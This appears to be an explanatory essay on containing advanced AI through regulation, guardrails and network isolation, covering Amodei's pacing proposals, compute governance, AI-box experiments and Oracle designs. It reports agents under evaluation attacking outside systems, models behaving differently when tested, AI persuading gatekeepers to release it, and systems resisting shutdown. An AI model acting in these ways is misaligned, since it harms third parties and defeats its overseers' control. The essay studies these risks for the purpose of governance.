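# Can government committees, regulation and internet restrictions contain advanced AI systems?

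## What containing an AI system means

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping its effects, or its development, within limits that people have set. The subject became central to politics in 2026. AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems, including those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, after which the episode is named. Anthropic, a competitor, later postponed training its next model. The White House produced an Accord on Super Intelligence and took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Much of the year's debate centres on two essays by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

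The possible limits on AI systems depend on how the systems work. An AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training adjusts those numbers, over a vast quantity of examples, until the model's outputs are good. In practice the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, mostly in the form of specialised chips. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. So only a few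 companies and other bodies, here called developers, train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

On its own, a model only produces outputs such as text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision. A limit can therefore apply to the model itself or to the tools around it.

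### Three aims under one word

People use "contain" for three different aims, and each restrains a different party: the system, its users or its maker.

One aim of containment is to keep a system from acting outside its environment, meaning the computers, accounts and data that its operators have assigned to it. This can fail without anyone intending harm. In the Hugging Face incident, as Amodei describes it, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Such a breach is much less serious than what Bengio and colleagues call "loss of control", in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Their evidence ends in December 2025, and they judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the incident had done minimal damage, but he worried that within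 six to twelve months a swarm of agents that was more capable and no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one well-placed executive's forecast, and nobody has measured anything of the kind.

A second aim is to keep people from misusing a system that does what they want. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, and they cite evidence from companies' own security analyses that criminal and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Confining a system to its sandbox, a closed software environment for training or testing, does little to prevent misuse, because the harmful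 output may be text that an authorised user reads and uses elsewhere.

The remaining aim is to keep developers from building or releasing a system too soon. They work under commercial pressure and may move on to a more capable model before anyone understands the present one. Amodei's version of this restraint is "pacing", in which companies continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn. He thinks this process has begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand the results.

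Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still break into a stranger's server while doing a harmless task. A developer with a well-isolated laboratory may still train its next model far too early.

### Committees, guardrails and isolation

Governments and companies have three main ways to try to contain an AI system. The oldest is the public body, whose effect depends largely on whether it has legal power. An advisory committee can only study and recommend. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes how Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, which had no binding force. The forums led to a report that mostly recommended new funding, while bills on deceptive election material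 and on safeguards for high-risk systems failed to become law. Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed the closed format from the start and partly blame it for the failure; Schumer blamed Senate Republicans.

A regulator can demand information, impose conditions or forbid an activity. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the order within weeks, which is one reason Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a specialised agency.

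Guardrails are measures that stop a model from giving certain help or taking certain actions. Developers build some into the model through training, for example by teaching it to refuse. Others are separate from the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and monitors that look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. Bengio and colleagues report that none of these works reliably in all contexts, and that developers can get more protection by layering them, which engineers call defence-in-depth.

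Network isolation means limiting or removing a system's connections to other computers, especially over the internet. A sandbox may allow a few monitored connections, while an air gap, the strictest form, allows none to any outside network. Bengio and colleagues rate sandboxing as effective at limiting the harm an agent can do, but note that it also prevents the agent from doing some of the work people want from it. For example, an agent without web access cannot book a flight.

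| Means | Keeping a system inside its environment | Keeping people from misusing it | Keeping it from being built or released too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees and regulators | Indirectly. A regulator can require isolation and tests, but a law does not itself stop a running agent. | Indirectly. A regulator can require safeguards and punish offenders. | Yes, within its jurisdiction, if it has legal power. A committee can only recommend. |
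| Guardrails | In part. Training and monitoring can make unwanted actions rarer. | Yes, though imperfectly, while the developer runs the model. Someone who holds the weights can remove many of them. | No. |
| Network isolation | Yes. This is its purpose. | Very little. It narrows the circle of people who can reach a system, but a product for the public cannot stay isolated. | No. An air gap in one laboratory does nothing about a rival's training run. |

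The last column has the fewest entries because timing is a decision that people make, so only legal power, agreement among developers or a developer's own restraint can affect it. A running agent, by contrast, is contained mainly by technical barriers. A licensing law acts on companies, through inspections and penalties, and someone still has to build the barrier that the licence requires. In practice, legal and technical means depend on each other. Regulators have little to prescribe unless technical safeguards exist, and if no outsider checks those safeguards, everyone else has to take the developer's word for them. This is why there is interest in embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

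### Where in a model's life a limit can apply

Developers build models in steps that overlap. Four stages matter for containment: training, internal use, release, and use by customers.

Training begins with the most expensive step, pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues say that this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Limits can work at this stage because so much hardware is costly and policies on access to chips affect it directly. They are becoming somewhat less effective, because developers have learned to spread training over several data centres, and because more of the recent gains come from refinement after pre-training and from extra compute when the model is used. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve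 the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend), according to the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026).

The next stage is internal use, which outsiders see least. A developer can use a new model for its own coding and research for as long as it likes before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover this use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were under evaluation, so limits on customers would not have applied to them. For this reason, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Amodei's proposed "speed limit" would restrict internal use. For 60 to 90 days, or longer if regulators extended the period, a developer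 could not use a frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

Regulators have traditionally controlled technologies at release, as they do with medicines and aircraft. The Commerce Department's order applied at this stage, as do proposals for compulsory testing before a model goes on sale. These controls are only as reliable as the tests they use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

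After customers start using a model, the developer can still watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once, as long as the model runs on machines the developer controls and customers send requests and receive answers. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls over copies that other people run on their own machines.

### Why copies of weights stay out

A model's weights are a computer file, and copying the file leaves the original in place. Hosting sites can take down a published model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. It does not stop a determined one, who needs only a single copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot force a correction onto copies that others hold. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to undo its refusals and run it without its original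 filters.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers and companies without hundreds of millions of dollars can study open-weight models and adapt them, for example to languages that large developers neglect. Hospitals and firms can run them without sending private data to anyone. For a model that is too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. A developer can't reverse the decision, though, and has to make it before knowing everything the model can do.

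Weights can also be stolen. A thief would get the most capable models without having a developer's commercial or legal reasons for caution. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. They expect some remedies, such as securing the supply of hardware, to take years.

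Some of a model's ability can spread even if its weights never leave the developer. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. A student cannot advance the state of the art this way, but it can cheaply close part of the gap with the leading models, which matters for any limit that relies on restricting the best models to a few people or organizations.

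### What would count as success

Perfect prevention, the most demanding standard, means that no breach, misuse or premature release ever happens. Amodei writes that risks never fall to precisely zero, but that the right choices can make them very small. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect some incidents to happen despite risk management, so they see an important role for society's ability to absorb such shocks and recover from them.

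In road safety and banking, the usual standard is a lower rate of harm. Whether that is good enough for AI depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Suppose a safeguard fails on average once in a thousand attempts, each independent of the others. Over ten thousand attempts, it will fail about ten times, and the chance that it never fails is roughly 1 in 22,000. That is a very good result if the attempts are frauds, because about ten succeed instead of ten thousand. But if one failure is enough to put a dangerous model's weights on the open internet, the same safeguard will almost certainly delay the release rather than prevent it.

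The third standard is time gained, because postponement can be worthwhile. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on safety work. He adds that a slowdown made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. On this view, the value of a delay depends on what work it makes possible and what everybody else does in the meantime.

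Much of the disagreement about containment comes from people holding it to different standards. Amodei thinks rules and safeguards can work in the sense of lowering risk and giving people more time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him on the need for pacing, as Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Others hold that no barrier can contain a system more capable than its makers, so anything short of perfect prevention eventually fails. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, leans this way in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. A third camp believes that restraint gives an advantage to those who ignore it. Many officials in the Trump administration fear that a pause would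 aid China, according to a Politico writer quoted by The Week in *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). The camps overlap, since Amodei himself calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

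## The case that regulation can hold AI developers back

People who think regulation can work start from the claim that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed. In his November essay, Amodei argues that it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Companies decide these things, and governments have long experience of influencing company decisions.

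Anthropic has relied on setting an example, a strategy Amodei calls the "Race to the Top." The company adopts a safety practice, job candidates tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic because of it, and the rivals copy it. Amodei still believes in this strategy but no longer thinks it is enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of the essay, his reason is that one company ignoring good practice could endanger the public, so compliance has to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

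Amodei's demands grew over the year. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests in four areas of risk and for government power to block dangerous models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, after the Hugging Face incident, he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The November essay outlines a law. Others also considered how the law should respond to the incident. In a brief for the Brennan Center, Toh argued that the law should cover internal use, and scholars met at Harvard Law School to discuss how government should respond to the attack, as described in Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

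### One model's path through the proposed law

A law that follows Amodei's five principles would require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the requirements that this assessment cover alignment, monitoring and security, and that the company do another one before it starts using the model internally. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents that it attributes to the model.

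Zvi Mowshowitz supports this requirement but doubts that anyone can define the report tightly enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming it. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. If no outsider checks a risk assessment, its reliability depends on the company's good faith.

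So government agencies, or organisations the government licenses, would test the model too. They would look for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks, signs that people could lose control of the model, and threats to national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, officials could stop the company from releasing the model, training it or using it internally.

Large developers already test their models, as Mowshowitz points out, so the main thing a law could add is consequences, but legislators can easily draft a law without them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. Such a rule restrains developers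 only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with them.

Officials may also misuse a power to block. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Commerce Department's order in June gives Anthropic reason to take this seriously. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In American law that would normally mean written reasons and a right to go to court. This would make abuse harder, but it would not help an honest official decide what to do when test results are ambiguous. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the power anyway, because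 the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Evaluators would be embedded in the company throughout this process. They could come from the government or from licensed private organisations, according to Business Standard. They would compare what the company does with what it claims to do, and Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as the finished model. An outside tester who receives only the finished model could not tell, for example, whether the company had skipped a security check three months earlier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check at the level of "nuts and bolts".

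Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this kind of access. Mowshowitz says they give evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. This is an argument for a law that could require companies to open their files and evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

The company then waits 60 to 90 days, during which it may use its new model for safety work but not to improve later models. Amodei chose a waiting period because it is hard to separate acceptable from dangerous uses of AI in AI research. Companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he calls "full" recursive self-improvement and considers dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting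 period leaves most routine jobs unaffected, because older models can do them, and gives people time to study each new model before it helps build the next one.

Under the last principle, once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer could not continue training it or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and according to Diario TI the essay does not propose any values. Pankit Desai, head of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that the principle therefore cannot be enforced yet, because Amodei concedes that the necessary measures of capability are still in development.

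Desai is right about this principle. His objection also applies, less strongly, to the waiting period, which covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities" and so needs a definition of "significantly". His objection does not apply to risk assessments, incident reports or embedded evaluators, which a legislature could require without agreeing on any numbers. A sensible legislature would require those first and use what the evaluators learn to set the thresholds.

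### What Anthropic does without a law

Anthropic has started to follow parts of this scheme voluntarily. Amodei presents the measures as experiments, and the company can end them at any time.

The best-known example is Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, its CEO, says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Small-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has also begun to require its most sensitive training to run on computer clusters that few people can access, which should make the model weights harder to steal.

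Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that even a developer that prides itself on caution had many to fix.

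Anthropic's own version of the speed limit is a 14-day wait, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose. He said that Anthropic's wait may grow, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see the new one. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. The one piece of independent support for the delay is Anthropic's October share prospectus, in which the company told investors that it had postponed a pre-training run by more than a month. A false statement there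 would expose the company to legal action, so the post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

The evaluators have produced more substantial evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The finding was unflattering for a company that was calling for a slowdown, and the public learned of it because an outside evaluator had access to the company. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI, so other experts cannot fully check METR's work.

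A company that slows down alone also gives up part of its lead, and its shareholders may not tolerate that for long. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a law makes every domestic rival wait too, the company loses much less of its lead. OpenAI's competing proposal, published within hours of the essay, relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Such an agreement can also limit the loss, but only while every signatory keeps to it.

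### Few developers and a great many chips

Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator can know each of them well, which is not true of most software. One person can write a computer virus at home, but nobody trains a frontier model that way. In the United States' debate over testing, the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It thinks that is few enough for the government to run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

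The machinery is also hard to hide. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared compute with the other main ingredients of AI, which are data and algorithms, and found that it has four properties useful to a regulator:

- It is detectable. Frontier training needs large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity.
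- It is excludable. A government can keep chips from a buyer because they are physical goods, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, look up how fast they are and estimate how much calculation they can do in a month.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

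Because of these properties, a government can require companies to report large training runs, and it can compare the reports with chip sales and electricity use. It can also direct chips towards some users and away from others, and cut off the supply to a company that breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues warn that careless versions of these policies could invade privacy and concentrate power, so they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

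Compute is much less useful as a measure of danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But better data and algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, and small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Developers can also improve a model's abilities through distillation from a stronger model, or by using more compute when the model runs, which doesn't count toward the training total. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models as methods improve.

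Hooker's criticism is convincing against a law that relies on a compute threshold alone to judge whether a model is dangerous. It is weaker against a law that uses compute to choose which companies to examine and then checks what their models can do. A tax office similarly uses income to decide whom to audit, without assuming that everyone above the line has cheated. The agency still has to keep adjusting the threshold, and it needs another way to notice a small model with dangerous abilities.

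Amodei wants the final decision to rest on capability. That avoids Hooker's objection but runs into Desai's, because capability is harder to measure than compute. Lifland thinks it is more promising to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research and development. Such a cap would not depend on anyone's judgement of how dangerous a model is, though inspectors would still have to distinguish research from serving customers. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of a common yardstick based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would help a regulator compare companies, but it could not replace tests for specific dangers, because a model's skill at predicting text does not show whether it can design a pathogen.

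### Aircraft, medicines and banks

Amodei often compares AI with industries that governments already regulate. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha's commentary on Amodei's June essay, argues that societies do not ban aircraft or medicines just because they can kill people, but build up rules on testing, certification, liability and recall. The comparison shows that strict regulation and a thriving industry can coexist. However, the regulators of those industries can each measure something that an AI regulator cannot yet.

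In aviation, American and European rules expect manufacturers to show that a fault that could bring down an airliner has around a one in a billion chance of occurring per flight hour. Because a billion hours of test flights would be impractical, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. An AI model has no comparable parts, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting at once, and nobody has failure rates for individual weights.

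Medicines are a closer comparison, because regulators often approve drugs whose workings scientists only partly understand. They rely on controlled trials, which measure a drug's effect by comparing patients who take it with patients who do not. The results apply outside the trial because the drug acts the same way there. AI models do not reliably behave the same way in tests and in real use, since Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish between the two. Drug trials can also take years, and a frontier model may be out of date in months.

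Bank supervision is the precedent for embedded evaluators. Some large banks have examiners who work on site, see internal documents and talk to staff. These examiners also have agreed measures, such as the ratio of a bank's own capital to its risky assets, which must stay above a legal minimum. AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio. Banking also shows that access is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators inside an AI company could fail in the same way, so they need a regulator that is willing to act on what they find.

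Karnofsky described this gap two years earlier in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He contrasted AI with nuclear power, where operators commonly carry out extensive risk assessments, and thought research alone could easily take decades to bring AI to the same maturity. He suggested companies adopt rough safety commitments early, see what goes wrong and revise them often, much as they develop their products. Policymakers could encourage this without writing detailed rules too soon.

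The history of drug regulation supports this case up to a point. The United States began to require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale in 1938, but did not require evidence that drugs work until 1962. The regulator began before the science of drug testing was complete, and its demands gave companies a reason to develop that science. An AI regulator could likewise begin with disclosure and inspection, and add stricter tests as they become available. It would have to learn much faster than the drug regulator did, and a mistake might be harder to reverse than the sale of a bad medicine.

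### Who would write the rules

An obvious suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules because they would protect it from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of its regulator. Desai thinks American companies are losing to better and cheaper Chinese models and want barriers they can define themselves. Le Pogam likewise expects the established companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep new competitors out.

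Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. Two state laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already take this approach, with provisions that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups say that their compliance burdens rise anyway. This is plausible, since a large customer may demand the same paperwork from every supplier, for example. So an exemption reduces the problem, but legislators should ask small companies whether it works in practice.

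In the essay, Amodei also rejects two favours that a self-interested company would be expected to want. The first is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. He says federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states are free to exceed in most areas. The second is protection from lawsuits. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz, who is usually tough on Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both.

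Anthropic's conduct is less consistent than the essay. In its June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic accepted preemption for the specific safety functions that a federal law covers, while leaving other matters to the states. In October, a draft bill from the company that would have overridden state laws became public, according to TechCrunch, as cited by Diario TI. In the same report, Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever it writes in its essays. The company may have changed its mind in November. We can find out by seeing which bill its lobbyists support when Congress is considering a real one.

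None of this shows that the five principles are bad policy, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as seat belt makers do. But it is a strong reason to keep Anthropic and its competitors out of drafting thresholds and choosing evaluators. An evaluator whose income depends on being invited back has an incentive to be lenient, which is an argument for the government to appoint and pay evaluators.

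### How much time the proposals would gain

Many critics think the proposal is too weak, and some have tried to estimate its effect. Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. He generously assumed that a wait of 60 to 90 days would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in an AI model. This would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

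These are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of events that have never happened, but the pattern is easy to explain. A company that cannot use its newest model for research still has its previous model, its staff and its chips, so while it waits it loses only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. Postponing a training run slows the company even less if researchers spend those weeks improving the methods that the run will use. If this is right, the measure that made the headlines matters far less than the less publicized 14-day rule, and neither would gain anything close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide.

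Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), written after he read the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from critical levels of capability. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the schedule by its full length, six would add 84 days. Some politicians want to go further than slowing down. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

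An advocate of regulation can accept most of this. The length of a waiting period is a number in a statute, and an agency that can already impose 90 days can impose 300. Setting up the agency, the reporting duties and the inspectors is much harder, and every stricter policy, including a ban, would need all three. Lifland himself calls the waiting period promising and mainly wants it to be longer.

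Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international agreement. Lifland believes that learning to align AI that is more capable than people would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues instead that the United States could slow down considerably by itself and keep its lead. A competent national regulator might be enough if Amodei is right about the difficulty of alignment, but if Lifland is right, it would gain a few useful months and then face systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

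## The case that no barrier holds against a more capable system

Lifland doubts that anyone will soon know how to align an AI system more capable than people. According to an older argument, nobody could contain such a system either. Most versions concern superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody is known to have built one, so the argument relies on reasoning and comparisons, and weaker systems provide only indirect evidence.

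### From the AI box to a call for a ban

Around 2000, people who discussed the dangers of AI often proposed running the system on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its programmers, and letting it out once they were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, replied that a system much smarter than people would persuade its programmers to let it out. When others insisted that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI while a doubter played the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end.

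Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. He later played three more games, winning one and losing two. The rules forbid both players to reveal the conversation, so outsiders don't know how he won. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games show that some people who are certain they would refuse can change their minds within hours, but not that everyone would, since two gatekeepers held out.

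Ten years later, in *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an Oracle, a boxed AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as one of four ways to limit what a system can do. The others are incentives (making the system depend on rewards that people control), stunting (giving it poor hardware or data) and tripwires (shutting it down automatically at signs of danger). Bostrom contrasts all four with attempts to give the system goals that people would endorse. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher explains that Bostrom wants these methods in place before a system becomes superintelligent because afterwards it might have such an advantage over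 people that nobody could impose anything on it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, so nobody should build one.

The recurring argument against containment in these works has four premises: a useful system must produce outputs, those outputs act on the world through people, a system more capable than its makers will find routes they did not foresee, and a single failure may be irreversible.

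The argument also depends on the system having a motive to escape, because a system with no tendency to get out would stay even in a weak box. Bostrom argues that having more resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal, so the system would not have to hate people or long for freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers cannot choose a model's goals precisely, because training rewards good behaviour without revealing the goals behind it. Anyone who believes that developers can reliably train good goals has little reason to worry about the rest of the argument.

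### Useful systems and narrow outputs

A computer that sends nothing out is safe but useless. Between that and a general assistant are systems with very narrow outputs. For example, mathematicians could ask a system only for proofs in a formal language and check every step with a small program that they fully understand. A false proof would fail the check however clever the system is, and nobody would have to read anything written to persuade them.

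Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs of this kind. Their low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a short list of answers. A choice among eight options carries three bits, whereas a page of free text carries thousands, so the system has far less room to manipulate anyone. But the bits add up, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million messages. The design therefore has to reward the system for each answer separately, so that it gains nothing by spreading a plan over many answers.

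The other design, the counterfactual Oracle, answers as though nobody will read what it writes. Occasionally, a machine picks an answer at random, hides it from everyone and later compares it with what happened. Only these hidden answers count towards the system's score, so it cannot raise its score by manipulating readers.

Supporters of the containment argument can reply that these designs work only for questions with short or checkable answers. The counterfactual Oracle could predict next month's rainfall but not design a vaccine, because no machine can score a design that nobody has tried. Both designs also assume that developers can make a system pursue exactly the score they intend, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

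Even so, the objection shows that the premise is not necessarily true, because some useful systems could work through a very narrow channel. The premise is much more accurate as a prediction about the industry. Developers sell agents that write software, send email and browse the web, and a company that offered only an Oracle would lose most of its customers.

### The people who read the answers

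Yudkowsky's games gave one person the sole power to release the AI and forbade him to consult friends. By contrast, banks often require two people to open a vault, and the American military has a similar rule for nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky suggested that future tests could use a committee of gatekeepers, with release requiring a majority or unanimous vote, but warned that this would take much more time.

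A committee should be harder for an AI to persuade than one person, but less so than if its members decided independently. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of persuading any given gatekeeper, and five must all agree. If their decisions were independent, its chance would be one in 100,000. In practice, they would hear the same arguments and probably defer to the same experts, so whatever persuades one could persuade the others.

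The bigger difficulty is that a real system does not need to ask for its release. In Yudkowsky's game, the AI won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decided to let it out. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a machine that could free it did not count. Outside the game, an engineer who runs code without understanding it may let the system out without deciding to, and a committee that votes on release never sees that code.

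People can sensibly respond by using only the outputs they understand, but they then give up the most valuable ones, which nobody could have produced or easily checked without the system. People lose even this safeguard for routine steps when the system is an agent, because it acts directly and they see the results later, if at all.

### Routes that nobody foresaw

People who argue that no barrier would hold say they need not describe how a system would escape. They compare the situation to an amateur playing chess against the best program, who cannot predict its moves but can be confident of losing. If they could list every escape route, they argue, the system's developers could too, and would block them all.

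Bostrom gives an example from electronics that involves no intelligence. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, using a program that imitates evolution. Some of the resulting circuits worked as radio receivers instead, picking up a signal from nearby computers. The search had used a feature of the room that the experimenters had not considered part of the problem.

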